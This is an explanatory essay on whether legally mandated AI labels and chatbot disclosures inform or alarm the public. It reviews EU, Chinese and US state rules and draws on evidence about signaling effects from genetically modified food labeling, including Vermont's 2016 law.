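# Do mandated AI warnings and labels inform the public about risk or alarm it?

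## Which AI labels the law requires, and when a label distorts beliefs

AI labels are notices on AI products, or on text, images, audio and video from AI systems, that tell people what they are dealing with. The European Union, China and twelve US states have passed laws requiring such labels. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), Justine Gluck and Rafal Fryc counted about 126 chatbot bills across 37 states in a single year. Labels required by law are a form of mandated disclosure, which is any information that a law requires a seller or platform to show, whether or not it mentions harm. A warning is a disclosure that names a harm or tells people to take care. Most AI labels now in force are disclosures but not warnings, and it is an open question whether the public notices the difference.

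Defenders say that labels inform the public. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argued in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) that Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read. In China, the head of the internet regulator's technology bureau says labeling has reduced disinformation and raised public awareness, according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, though the official is assessing their own policy.

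Critics object that compulsory labels frighten people about products that may be quite safe, but also that people stop noticing labels at all, and these two complaints are in tension. The first is familiar from older fights over genetically modified food and chemical warnings in California. The European Commission concedes some of this in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which advise companies to avoid habituation, the fading of attention to a notice after repeated viewing (web designers call it "banner blindness"). Opposing chatbot laws does not necessarily mean opposing labels. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by a Washington technology think tank, warns legislators against "moral panic" and favors transparency in the same list of recommendations.

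### The four kinds of label and the laws behind them

**Content labels** mark a single item, such as a picture or an article, as the work of AI, usually with the words "AI-generated". The EU also offers optional icons, and in user tests people recognized the basic icon better when a word such as "modified" appeared beside it, according to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*. These labels are process-based, meaning they describe how an item was made, while harm-based labels, such as "may mislead", describe what may go wrong.

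In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires organizations that use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes and AI-written text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility, so an unlabeled news article may still have come from an AI system. Companies that build generative systems must also put machine-readable marks in the output, which software can detect but readers generally cannot. Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. The law firm COBALT (2026) noted that an amending regulation that summer postponed other parts of the Act but not this date. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, generative systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to add the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide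 turnover.

China's rules, in force since September 1, 2025, are older and in one respect more finely graded. The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025, AGORA translation) require a platform that finds a hidden AI mark in a file to label the item as synthetic. If there is no mark but the uploader declares AI use, the platform must tell viewers that the item might be synthetic. If the platform only detects traces of AI, it must tell them that the item is suspected to be synthetic. The three labels reflect how certain the item's origin is, so a harmless cartoon and a fraudulent video can carry the same label.

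**Interaction disclosures** let people know that they are talking to a machine. The Commission's sample wording is "You are interacting with an AI system", and the guidelines rule out vaguer wording, such as a general statement that a website's services use AI. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, though the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including AI companions and advice on health or money. No notice is needed where it is obvious that people are talking to AI, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly.

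In the United States, the states have taken the lead, mostly with laws on companion chatbots, which maintain a human-like relationship with a user. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared all twelve laws in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require a clear disclosure that the user is communicating with AI, but they differ on how often. New York requires a notice that the user is "not communicating with a human" at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025). California requires a reminder every three hours only for users the operator knows to be minors, and the reminder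 must also suggest taking a break. For other users, the duty to disclose depends on what a reasonable person would believe, a test the law doesn't explain. In *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the law firm Skadden suggested that companies may want to disclose even where they think many customers would realize they are not talking to a human. That is sensible legal advice, but it means the notice will often appear where users already know they are talking to AI.

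The repeated reminders are meant to interrupt users' attachment to a chatbot more than to inform them. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), the New York legislator Alex Bores described people who know they are talking to an AI and still come to treat it as a person. Anyone who tested the reminders only by asking users whether the chatbot is human would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that they are useless.

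Similar rules for AI companions took effect in China on July 15, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI. When a user shows signs of dependence, providers must add pop-up reminders and a notice of time spent for every two consecutive hours of use.

New York's newest law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, bans twelve design features in chatbots that talk with children, including flattery and any suggestion that the chatbot is alive or feels human emotions. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), adds no label requirement and keeps the older notice duty in place. Gluck, in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior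 with kids* (2026), took the law as a sign that states are moving past basic disclosures toward regulating how chatbots work.

**Warnings about a named harm** are much scarcer, and American courts limit how far a state can compel a company to issue them. The nearest thing in force is in California, where every companion platform must disclose that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. This warns parents to take care without naming the harm or indicating its size. The label is also binary, so it is identical on a cautious product and a reckless one. A New York bill, A 3411, does name a harm, since it would require generative AI systems to carry a notice that their outputs may be inaccurate. The legislature passed it on March 9, 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning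 Bill* (2026), and it was still awaiting the governor's decision on July 31, according to Entertainment Partners' *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Transparency Bill* (2026). China's companion rules require providers to display safety risk warnings prominently to elderly users.

The law prescribes the contents of **published risk reports** more than their wording. California's report on companion chatbots, for example, must cover "protocols put in place to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". From July 2027, operators must file it each year with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must post the data online, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* analysis explains. A second California law, signed in September 2026, requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit. A New York law effective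 in January 2027 requires developers of the most advanced AI to write safety plans and alert regulators to threatening incidents within 72 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025).

Much of this information goes to officials and never reaches consumers. In the EU, makers of general-purpose models must give documentation to authorities and to firms that build on the models, but they have to publish only a summary of the training content (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). That summary is useful to copyright holders, but a parent wondering about a chatbot would learn little from it.

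### Three tests of an accurate belief

The Commission argues that interaction notices let people "calibrate their trust" in what they read, because they know they are dealing with AI. But the words "AI-generated" do not indicate how reliable a text is. The same label will lower the trust of a reader who thinks AI text is nearly always wrong and raise the trust of one who thinks it is nearly always right. So whether labels inform or alarm people depends on how their resulting beliefs compare with the facts.

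That comparison takes three tests. The first is absolute size. A calibrated belief about a risk matches the best available estimate of its size, though it is hard to decide which estimate is best for an AI product. The second is ranking accuracy, or whether people correctly see which of several products is riskier, even if their absolute estimates are off. The third is relative risk, which compares a product's risk with that of the alternative people would actually switch to if the label put them off. That alternative often carries no label.

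A label can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Suppose people bring tax questions to chatbot A, chatbot B or an online forum. A law then requires both chatbots, but not the forum, to carry the line "may give wrong answers".

| Source of advice | Actual wrong answers per 100 | People's estimate before the label | People's estimate after the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 4 | 1 | 7 |
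| Chatbot B | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Online forum | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The label has reduced the average error in people's estimates for the two chatbots from 4.5 points to 2. But people used to know that A was the better chatbot, and now they think the two are equal. They have also reversed their view of the forum, which they now think is slightly safer than either chatbot, even though a person who leaves A for the forum triples their chance of a wrong answer.

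The opposite can also happen. Suppose the law had required "lower risk" on A and "higher risk" on B, and people had then guessed 15 and 30 wrong answers per 100. They would have ranked the two correctly, but their absolute estimates would have been far worse than with no label. A study that reports only one of the three results can therefore support either side, depending on which one it reports.

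An average estimate can be correct even when individual beliefs are wrong. If chatbot A errs 4 times in 100, but half the public thinks it never errs and the other half thinks it errs 8 times in 100, the mean estimate is exactly right although everyone is wrong. It is safer to measure the size of each person's error and then average those.

### Inflation, deflation and misdirection

Inflation is a distortion in which a label makes people see a risk as larger than it is. In the example, the label leads people to think chatbot A errs 7 times in 100 when it actually errs 4 times. This is what critics mean when they say labels alarm the public.

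The opposite distortion is deflation, or false reassurance. In the forum example, people had always underestimated the forum's errors, but this did little harm until the label sent them there from the chatbots. A label can also reassure directly. An adult who reads that companion chatbots may not suit some minors could reasonably conclude that they are fine for adults, a claim that is not in the notice and that nobody has established. An audited safety report might similarly reassure a reader who sees the word "audited" and reads no further.

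A label misdirects people when it leads them to worry about the wrong risk. The notices required by the state companion laws could plausibly do this. Tobey and colleagues found that all twelve laws pair the "this is AI" disclosure with a duty to detect suicidal thoughts in users and refer them to help, so legislators were plainly worried about something graver than users mistaking software for a person. A parent who sees only the notice may conclude that this mistake is the danger, warn their child about it, and overlook the risk to a child who knows exactly what the software is and confides in it every night. The parent's overall level of concern might be about right, but it would prompt the wrong precaution, and a survey with only the question "how risky is this product?" would miss the error.

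### Why lower sales do not prove distortion

A fall in sales or trust does not by itself prove that a label scared people, though critics often treat it as proof. They are assuming that people had the risk about right beforehand. In the tax example, people thought chatbot B gave 2 wrong answers in 100 when it gave 8, and some of them would have avoided it had they known. B's sales fall by the same amount whether those customers move to chatbot A, in which case the label has worked, or to the forum, in which case it has made people worse off.

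Some lost sales may also have nothing to do with risk. Some people don't want a condolence letter written by a machine, or want their money to go to a human illustrator, and they can act on these preferences without any false belief about danger. The label gives them the fact they wanted, which is the interest that Virkkunen's appeal to a right to know is meant to protect. Likewise, a drop in trust in AI-written text is a loss only if the earlier trust was deserved.

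Steady sales don't show that a label gave people accurate beliefs, either. Perhaps nobody read it, or it frightened some customers away while reassuring others into buying. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to ask people what they believe about the risk with and without the label, compare their answers with the best estimate, and find out what the customers who left used instead.

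## How a requirement to label can be read as evidence of danger

Many users learn nothing new from New York's recurring chatbot reminders but may still wonder why the state requires them. If they conclude that chatbots must be dangerous, that is a signaling effect, a change in belief caused by the existence of a label, or of a law requiring it, rather than by the label's wording.

Researchers have studied this effect most closely in genetically modified (GM) food, which comes from plants or animals whose genes people have altered in ways that do not occur naturally. Most scientists consider it safe to eat, but many shoppers doubt it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, formerly President Obama's chief of regulation, wrote in 2013 that GM labels "may well mislead and alarm consumers", especially if the government requires them. He expected many shoppers to suspect that officials and scientists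 had found something wrong with the food. The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk agreed in *Sunstein on GMO labeling*, and had made nearly the same argument five years earlier.

### The inference as arithmetic

Sunstein's shopper starts with some idea of how likely a product is to be dangerous. Then a law requires a label, and the shopper asks whether the state would have bothered if the product were safe. The less likely that seems, the more the law counts as evidence of danger. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, expresses this as:

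posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is how many times more likely the state is to require a label on a dangerous product than on a safe one.

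Suppose a shopper gives a product a 10% chance of being dangerous and thinks the state is four times as likely to require a label on a dangerous product as on a safe one. For example, of 1,000 products, 100 are dangerous, and the state requires labels on 40 of those and on 90 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 130 labeled products, 40 are dangerous, so learning that a label is required raises the shopper's estimate to about 31%. If the shopper thinks the state is equally likely to require labels on safe and dangerous products, the estimate stays at 10%.

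This inference is rational. If the state requires labels four times as often on dangerous products as on safe ones, 31% is the right answer, and a shopper who ignored the mandate would underestimate the risk. But the shopper will overestimate the risk if the assumed ratio is too high. If legislators require a label only because voters want to know how their food is made, and would do so whether or not it is harmful, the true ratio is 1. A shopper who assumed 4 would then have tripled their estimate of the risk because of a false premise, even though the calculation was correct.

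Of the 870 unlabeled products, 60 (7%) are dangerous, down from 10%. So anyone who reads a mandate as a warning about some products should feel slightly reassured about the rest.

How far a belief moves depends on where it began:

| Belief before the mandate | After it, if the ratio is 1 | After it, if the ratio is 1.5 | After it, if the ratio is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 4% |
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 31% |
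| 50% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 93% | 97% |

People who are already sure, one way or the other, hardly move. A mandate should therefore alarm the undecided most.

A labeling requirement can even reassure people. Lusk and Rozan (2008), in *Public Policy and Endogenous Beliefs*, reasoned that someone who thinks GM food is dangerous enough to ban may take a mere label as good news. For example, a worried shopper might give GM food a 20% chance of being safe, a 20% chance of being somewhat risky and a 60% chance of being very dangerous. The shopper might also think the state would require labels on 10% of safe products, 60% of somewhat risky ones and only 10% of very dangerous ones, because it bans most of those. Learning of the requirement would then lower this shopper's estimate of "very dangerous" from 60% to 30%. A trusting shopper with the same view of the state, who began at 80%,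 18% and 2%, would lower the estimate of "safe" from 80% to 42%.

### What people infer when they hear of a mandate

Lusk and Rozan tested their idea with a mail survey. People who believed that the government required labels on GM food were more likely to think the food unsafe, and less willing to eat or buy it, than people who thought there was no such rule or were unsure. The believers were mistaken, since the United States had no federal rule until Congress passed one in 2016, so federal labels can't explain their fear. But people who already distrusted GM food may have assumed that the government required labels on it. Lusk and Rozan estimated beliefs about policy and safety jointly to allow for this, though a single survey can't fully separate the two explanations.

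Juanjuan Zhang, a marketing professor at MIT, dealt with the problem by telling people about the policy. Her team approached people outside grocery stores, beside an organic food truck and in a university dining hall. Before asking how safe GM food was, they told one group that the government was considering mandatory labels and another that there was no requirement. The first group was much more concerned, Zhang reported in Cision's *Sometimes product safety labels send the wrong message*. This is better evidence than the mail survey, although people at a food truck and a campus can't show how large the effect is nationally. It is also unclear how much of the gap came from alarm in the first group and how much from reassurance in the second.

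How strongly people should take a mandate as evidence of danger depends on why they think the government acted. Bar-Gill, Schkade and Sunstein (2019) tested this in *Drawing False Inferences from Mandated Disclosures*. They recruited 1,675 Americans online and asked some about GM food and others about "Z25", an invented preservative. Each participant read that the government would do nothing, require a disclosure or require a warning. Some also read the government's reason, while others picked one from a list: the public's right to know, political pressure from lobbies, or new research. Everyone then rated the risk from 0 (definitely harmless) to 100 (definitely harmful).

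New research raised the ratings, as the model predicts. Political pressure left Z25's ratings unchanged and slightly lowered those of GM food. Surprisingly, the right to know raised Z25's ratings at least as much as new research did. Bar-Gill and colleagues class this as a false inference, because a government that believes in a right to know would require the label even if the ingredient were safe. The inference isn't obviously wrong, though. Governments leave most facts about food off the label, so a shopper might well suspect that they invoke a right to know only when they see some reason for concern.

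When participants had to guess why the government required GM labels, 16% chose new research, which was wrong, and 38% chose the right to know. Bar-Gill and colleagues add the two and conclude that up to 54% of consumers may draw a false inference, but that total looks too high. Some participants rated GM food before hearing what the government did. Compared with those ratings, a plain disclosure made no significant difference among people who put the government's action down to the right to know, while hearing that the government would do nothing lowered their ratings. This suggests the disclosure did not make this group more afraid, so 16% is a safer figure.

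The results supported the prediction about firm beliefs. Of the 8.6% of people who were completely certain beforehand that GM food was harmful or safe, 13.1% changed their rating, compared with 67.7% of everyone else.

### Experiments with labels on products

Shoppers usually see a label without any news about the law behind it, and the evidence that labels cause fear is much weaker in that setting. Costanigro and Lusk (2014), in *The signaling effect of mandatory labels on genetically engineered food*, ran two studies with about 200 people per group. In the first, people chose between apples. One group saw apples labeled under a mandatory scheme as containing GM ingredients or not, another saw voluntary "does not contain" labels, and a control group saw no mention of genetic modification, only of ripening with ethylene, a natural plant hormone. In the second study, people looked at a Cheerios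 box, and half of them saw a version with the small print "partially produced with genetic engineering". Those people noticed the line and disliked it. But people who had seen GM labels did not express consistently more concern about GM food than people who had not, in either study.

Costanigro and Lusk concluded that any signaling effect was probably too small for their samples to detect. With 200 people per group, a study will miss a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation more often than not, so a modest effect remains possible. Lusk's larger reservation, in *Might consumers interpret GMO labels as a warning label?*, is that a survey can't reproduce a government mandate. A real mandate comes with campaigns and news coverage, and Lusk thinks its effect could be more pronounced than anything in a survey. Costanigro and Lusk's participants may also never have thought about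 the government, whereas Zhang, and Bar-Gill and colleagues, made sure that theirs did. Surveys can also overstate an effect. They had predicted a large fall in demand, but retail data later showed no such fall, according to INFORMS's *Do Consumers Care about GMO Labeling When Making Buying Decisions?*.

People in the control group would pay about as much to avoid ethylene ripening as others would pay to avoid GM apples, although Lusk knew of no real controversy over ethylene. Many people ripen fruit with ethylene at home when they put a banana in the fruit bowl. Perhaps people become suspicious of any unfamiliar process once someone mentions it.

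Money tells a slightly different story. Liaukonyte, Streletskaya and Kaiser (2015), in *Noisy Information Signals and Endogenous Preferences for Labeled Attributes*, had 169 adults bid on seven foods, including a granola bar with GM ingredients, cheese involving growth hormones and gummy bears with a red dye. At the end the researchers drew one food and a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that price bought the food for it. Under this rule people do best by bidding what the food is worth to them. One group saw no label, a second saw "contains X", and a third saw "contains X" with a list of criticisms of X. The average bids were:

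| Type of shopper | No label | "Contains X" | "Contains X" with criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | $0.86 | $0.36 | $0.47 |
| Conventional | $0.84 | $0.80 | $0.58 |

Conventional shoppers barely reacted to the label alone but bid less when they also read the criticisms. Organic shoppers cut their bids by more than half when they saw only the label, and bid slightly more than that when they also read the criticisms. Liaukonyte and colleagues interpret this as a signaling effect, because organic shoppers who saw only the label seem to have imagined something worse than what the critics allege.

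The evidence for this explanation is thin. It rests on a difference of 11 cents, and only about 20 organic shoppers saw the bare label. Dislike of growth hormones may also account for much of the fall from 86 cents. People who already pay extra to avoid them will bid less for cheese once they learn that hormones were involved, even if they don't think hormones are any more dangerous than before.

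The same problem affects every study that measures only prices or purchases. In the auctions reported in *The effects of prior beliefs and learning on consumers' acceptance*, people with informed beliefs about genetic modification marked down GM-labeled food more than uninformed people did, perhaps because they already disliked it. *How consumers use mandatory GE labels* (2023) reports that Bansal and colleagues also found, in an Indian auction, that the information in a label mattered more than any negative signal.

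### "Contains" against "free of"

A presence label reads "contains X" and an absence label reads "free of X". Governments that require GM labels generally use presence labels, while voluntary schemes let producers use absence labels. In Costanigro and Lusk's apple study, people would pay more than twice as much to avoid GM apples when the label read "contains" as when it read "does not contain". The difference may partly reflect alarm, since people tend to give bad news more weight than good news.

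Some of the gap, however, may come from what people assume about unlabeled apples. Suppose a shopper values a non-GM apple at $1 more than a GM one and thinks half of all unlabeled apples are GM. Under a voluntary scheme, a certified non-GM apple is worth 50 cents more to the shopper than an unlabeled one. Under a mandatory scheme that the shopper trusts, an unlabeled apple is certainly not GM, so avoiding a labeled one is worth the full dollar. The premium doubles even though the shopper's view of GM food has not changed. Costanigro and Lusk mention this possibility themselves.

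Yeh, Gómez and Kaiser (2019), in *Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand*, found evidence that shoppers reason this way about unlabeled produce. They asked 1,306 Americans whether they would buy strawberries, apples and potatoes at a given price. Each person saw two of three versions ("Genetically Modified", "Not Genetically Modified" and unlabeled), in one of six orders. Counting only the first version each person saw, 41.5% would buy the GM produce, 65.2% the unlabeled and 78.7% the non-GM. Compared with unlabeled produce, the share willing to buy was 23.7 percentage points lower with the GM label and 13.5 points higher with the non-GM label.

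People who saw the GM produce first were much more willing to buy the unlabeled produce that followed, and 77.7% would buy it, almost as many as would buy produce with the non-GM label. They probably took "no label" to mean "not GM", which is sensible when the law requires GM produce to be labeled. If unlabeled produce had gained only because it looked better next to GM produce, non-GM produce should have gained too, but it rose by less than 2 points. Seeing the non-GM label first did not measurably reduce willingness to buy unlabeled produce (67.2%). The purchases were hypothetical, and Yeh and colleagues regard their estimates as upper bounds, partly because shoppers are less familiar with the official American term, "bioengineered".

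Absence labels do sometimes hurt unlabeled products. In a 2009 experiment, Kanter and colleagues found that labeling milk as coming from cows not treated with the growth hormone rBST lowered what people would pay for ordinary milk. Yeh and colleagues suggest that by 2019 shoppers had grown used to non-GM labels and no longer thought they implied anything about other products.

*GMO Labeling Policy and Consumer Choice* (2022), by Youngju Kim, SunAh Kim and Neeraj Arora, is the fullest comparison of the two kinds of label and reports four experiments. In the first, people chose among products in five categories. Both kinds of label cut the market share of GM food, and "contains GMO" cut it more. In the second, "contains GMO" labels also made people less attentive to price and more reluctant to buy anything in the category. In the third, showing both labels at once further strengthened the preference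 for non-GM food, according to Stone's *How GMO labels affect customer decision making with food purchases* (2022).

The fourth experiment tests signaling most directly because it varied the label's design. People who saw a positive GM label, such as a green logo, were less negative about GM food than people who saw a neutral one. SunAh Kim explained in UNSW BusinessThink's *GMO food labelling* that shoppers may read a green logo as an endorsement and a yellow one as a caution. Brazil's GM label is a yellow triangle, while the American logo looks friendlier. The design mattered most to people without strong opinions, and MSI's *The Perils of GMO Labeling* similarly reports that labels shifted demand most among people who had not already opposed GM food. That pattern is hard to explain by existing dislike, and the Bayesian model would predict it.

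People's intentions do not always match their choices. In *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* (2021), Oselinsky, Johnson and colleagues had 434 students accept or refuse each of 64 foods. GM labels did not change their choices, even though the students had negative attitudes toward genetic modification.

### The right-to-know reply

Leone (2016), in *Labeling GM Foods*, responded to Sunstein that many compulsory labels frighten nobody. American law requires labels to state when orange juice is made from concentrate and which country imported olive oil comes from, and shoppers don't read either as a hazard warning. This is a fair objection to Sunstein's claim that GM labels would "inevitably" raise suspicion. But the Bayesian model also explains why the orange juice label causes no alarm. Shoppers know what concentrate is and are sure it is harmless, so a mandate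 does little to change their beliefs. Many are unsure about GM food, so a mandate could change their beliefs more.

Leone's remedy is a disclaimer that the US Food and Drug Administration sees no significant difference in safety between GM and other food. Labels on rBST-free milk already carry a similar line. Bar-Gill and colleagues are open to the idea but caution that a sentence containing "GM food" and "hazardous" may worry people even when its meaning is reassuring. A producer also has little reason to pay for a public campaign that would benefit every competitor.

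Leone's deeper objection is that Sunstein would withhold a true fact from adults who have asked for it, because they might misunderstand it. In a 2013 New York Times poll, 93% of respondents wanted GM ingredients identified. Some people have reasons unrelated to safety. Shoppers who keep kosher may want to know that one GM salmon contains genetic material from the ocean pout, which is not a kosher fish. Others object to the herbicides that farmers use on GM crops. Surveys of perceived danger do not address these reasons. Bar-Gill and colleagues accept that shoppers with moral objections benefit from a label, though they suspect that some who cite morality are really worried about their health.

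Sunstein would decide whether to require a label by weighing its benefits against its costs. Lusk points out that the benefit is usually measured by how much people would pay for non-GM food. If the mandate itself makes people more afraid of GM food, they will pay more, and the mandate will seem more justified.

CAST (2024), an American council of agricultural science bodies, recommends requiring labels only where scientists have shown that a product harms human health, while leaving producers free to use voluntary ones. Under that rule, shoppers who took a mandate as a sign of danger would be right. The drawback is that people such as kosher shoppers would have to rely on sellers to volunteer the information. The rule would also eliminate most current AI labeling requirements, since the law requires "AI-generated" labels on harmless and harmful items alike.

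## What happened when labels for genetically modified food reached shops

Vermont is the only US state that has made food companies label GM ingredients. Its law took effect on July 1, 2016, and lasted four weeks before President Obama signed a federal law overriding it. The law let researchers study shoppers who saw mandatory labels in stores, rather than survey respondents who imagined them. Their results differ. Opposition to GM food seems to have fallen, cereal sales did not change, and soup sales dipped.

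### Four weeks of labels

Vermont's law required any packaged food with more than 0.9% GM ingredients by weight to state that it was "produced with genetic engineering" or "partially produced with genetic engineering". Manufacturers risked a fine of up to $1,000 a day for each product. According to *Consumer Purchasing Response to Genetically Engineered Labeling* (Thomas, Fan and Stevens, 2020), shops had six more months to sell unlabeled food packed before July, and nobody could sue a manufacturer in the first year. Some companies stopped shipping to Vermont, and the supermarket chain Price Chopper expected to lose at least 3,000 products. Others decided to label their food nationwide. Campbell's announced this in January 2016, and General Mills, Kellogg's and Mars followed in March.

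The timing and spread of the labels complicate every study of Vermont's law. Some labels reached Vermont before July, some arrived later or not at all, and shoppers in other states saw some of the same ones. A comparison of Vermont with another state therefore mostly measures the effect of living where the law and the argument over it were local news.

### Did opposition fall by 19%?

Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, combined 7,871 survey answers from Vermont and the rest of the United States and reported that Vermont's labeling law cut opposition to GM food by 19%. The result was evidence against Lusk's earlier argument that mandatory labels could alarm people.

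Kolodinsky and Lusk used opinion in the rest of the country to estimate how opinion in Vermont would have changed without the law. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in Vermont over the same period, before and after the labels arrived. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the strongest opposition or concern, Vermont's average fell from 3.85 to 3.62, while the average elsewhere rose from 3.23 to 3.27. The estimated effect was −0.28, which is sound only if opinion in Vermont would otherwise have changed by the same amount as opinion elsewhere.

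A drop of 0.28 is about 7% of Vermont's earlier average. The 19% comes from a model that gives Vermont and the rest of the country separate trends over time and estimates the effect at −0.594. Kolodinsky and Lusk added the trends in case opposition in Vermont was already falling before the labels. It was rising, so the model extends the rise and measures the drop from a higher line. They then divided 0.594 by the predicted average after labeling, 3.08. A percentage fall is usually calculated by dividing by the level from which opposition fell, which gives 16%.

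The averages from each survey show how fragile the result is:

| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the US | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016 (after labels) | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 (after labels) | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

The gap in the last survey is almost the same as in the first. The effect comes largely from a high reading just before the labels and a low one just after. Without the March 2016 surveys, the plain estimate shrinks to about −0.15. That March, the US Senate was debating a bill to block Vermont's law and the big food companies were announcing their labels, so opposition may have been unusually high and then subsided. If so, opposition did fall, but the labels may have had little to do with it.

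The two groups also answered different questions. Interviewers phoned Vermonters and asked whether they supported or opposed "the use of GMOs in the food supply". The national survey, conducted online, asked how concerned people were that GM food would pose a health hazard in what they ate over the next two weeks. Subtraction removes any constant difference between the questions, but events may also affect the answers differently. A food scare in the news could make people more worried about what they will eat soon without changing whether they support GMOs in the food supply. The Vermont question is also a poor measure of alarm, because people might drop their opposition once they can avoid GM food, even if they still think it is just as dangerous.

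Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels give people a sense of control, which earlier research links to lower perceived risk. They did not test this, and they leave open whether control, trust or something else explains the result. In another survey by Kolodinsky and two colleagues, which Thomas and colleagues summarize, only about a third of respondents reported seeing one of the Vermont labels. If only those people changed their minds, they must have moved by an average of about 0.85 points to produce an overall fall of 0.28, and by about 1.8 points to produce one of 0.594. Those are large changes to expect from a line of small print. People who never saw a label could still have found it reassuring that the state required one, but that would be an effect of the law rather than the label.

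### What shoppers bought

Sales data avoid the problem of mismatched questions, but they don't show what people believed. Adalja, Liaukonyte and colleagues (2023), in *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects*, concluded that Vermont's mandatory label had no effect on demand. But the legislative debate had already raised sales of products with voluntary non-GMO labels, even in states where no mandate took effect.

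An earlier version, *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (2021), describes the data and method. The team matched scanner records of breakfast cereal sales from 10,456 grocery stores between 2012 and 2017 to the list of products certified by the Non-GMO Project, a nonprofit that runs the leading voluntary label.

To find the effect of the mandatory label, they compared Vermont's sales in the months before July 2016 with sales in the rest of that year. The market shares of GM and non-GMO cereal did not change detectably. The researchers then compared Vermont with a "synthetic Vermont", a weighted mix of Maine counties whose cereal sales had previously tracked Vermont's, and again found no significant difference. GM cereal's share rose by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly four points either way, so the results do not rule out a fall of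 two points from a share of roughly 80%.

It is also uncertain whether the cereal boxes carried the label. Adalja and colleagues relied on company announcements and press releases to determine which cereals were labeled. Thomas and colleagues report that store visits suggested Kellogg's was not labeling its GM products as of November 2018, and that General Mills was doing so inconsistently. Those visits cannot show what was on shelves in 2016, but if many boxes had no label then, a finding of no effect is less surprising.

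There is more evidence on the debate over labeling. Adalja and colleagues measured public interest by how often people in each state searched Google for "GMO". Searches spiked when a legislature voted on labeling or a ballot measure came up, whether or not the measure passed. The team then followed 55 new non-GMO cereals as they arrived in 9,590 stores. The more people were searching in a state, the larger the market share a new cereal won there in its first six months.

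The published paper attributes 36% of the adoption of new non-GMO products to differences in awareness tied to legislative activity. The earlier version's similar figure, about a third, comes from comparing the average state with a hypothetical one in which nobody searched at all. Comparing months of heavy debate with ordinary months in the same states is more useful. Seventeen of the cereals arrived during peaks of debate and took an average of 0.65% of the market each. At ordinary levels of searching, the model predicts 0.46%, or 29% less.

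Vermont and Maine both passed labeling laws, but Maine's depended on other states passing similar ones and never took effect. The Vermont House approved its bill in May 2013. From then until March 2016, while no mandatory labels were on the shelves, the volume share of non-GMO cereal grew by about 1.6 percentage points more in Vermont than in a synthetic Vermont built from other states' data. That is a large difference, since these products had only about 4% of the market in the states that debated labels. Their share also grew more in stores just inside Vermont's borders than in stores just outside them in the same television markets.

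People who already dislike GM food will search for it, campaign against it and buy non-GMO cereal, so the debate may be a result of changing tastes. Adalja and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate the debate's effect from changes in taste, but some of their checks help. Prices and the range of products did not vary with searches. Searches a year later did not predict current sales, though they might have if the search index only picked up slow changes in taste.

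A second scanner-data study had a different result. *Consumer purchasing response to mandatory genetically engineered labeling* (2022), the published version of the work by Thomas, Fan and Stevens, compared Vermont stores with stores in control states. During the one month the law was in effect, sales of soup labeled as genetically engineered fell by 5.9%, while sales of non-GMO products rose by 2.5% and sales of organic products by 1.7%. All three trends reversed after the law ended, and sales of the labeled soup later rose by 6%.

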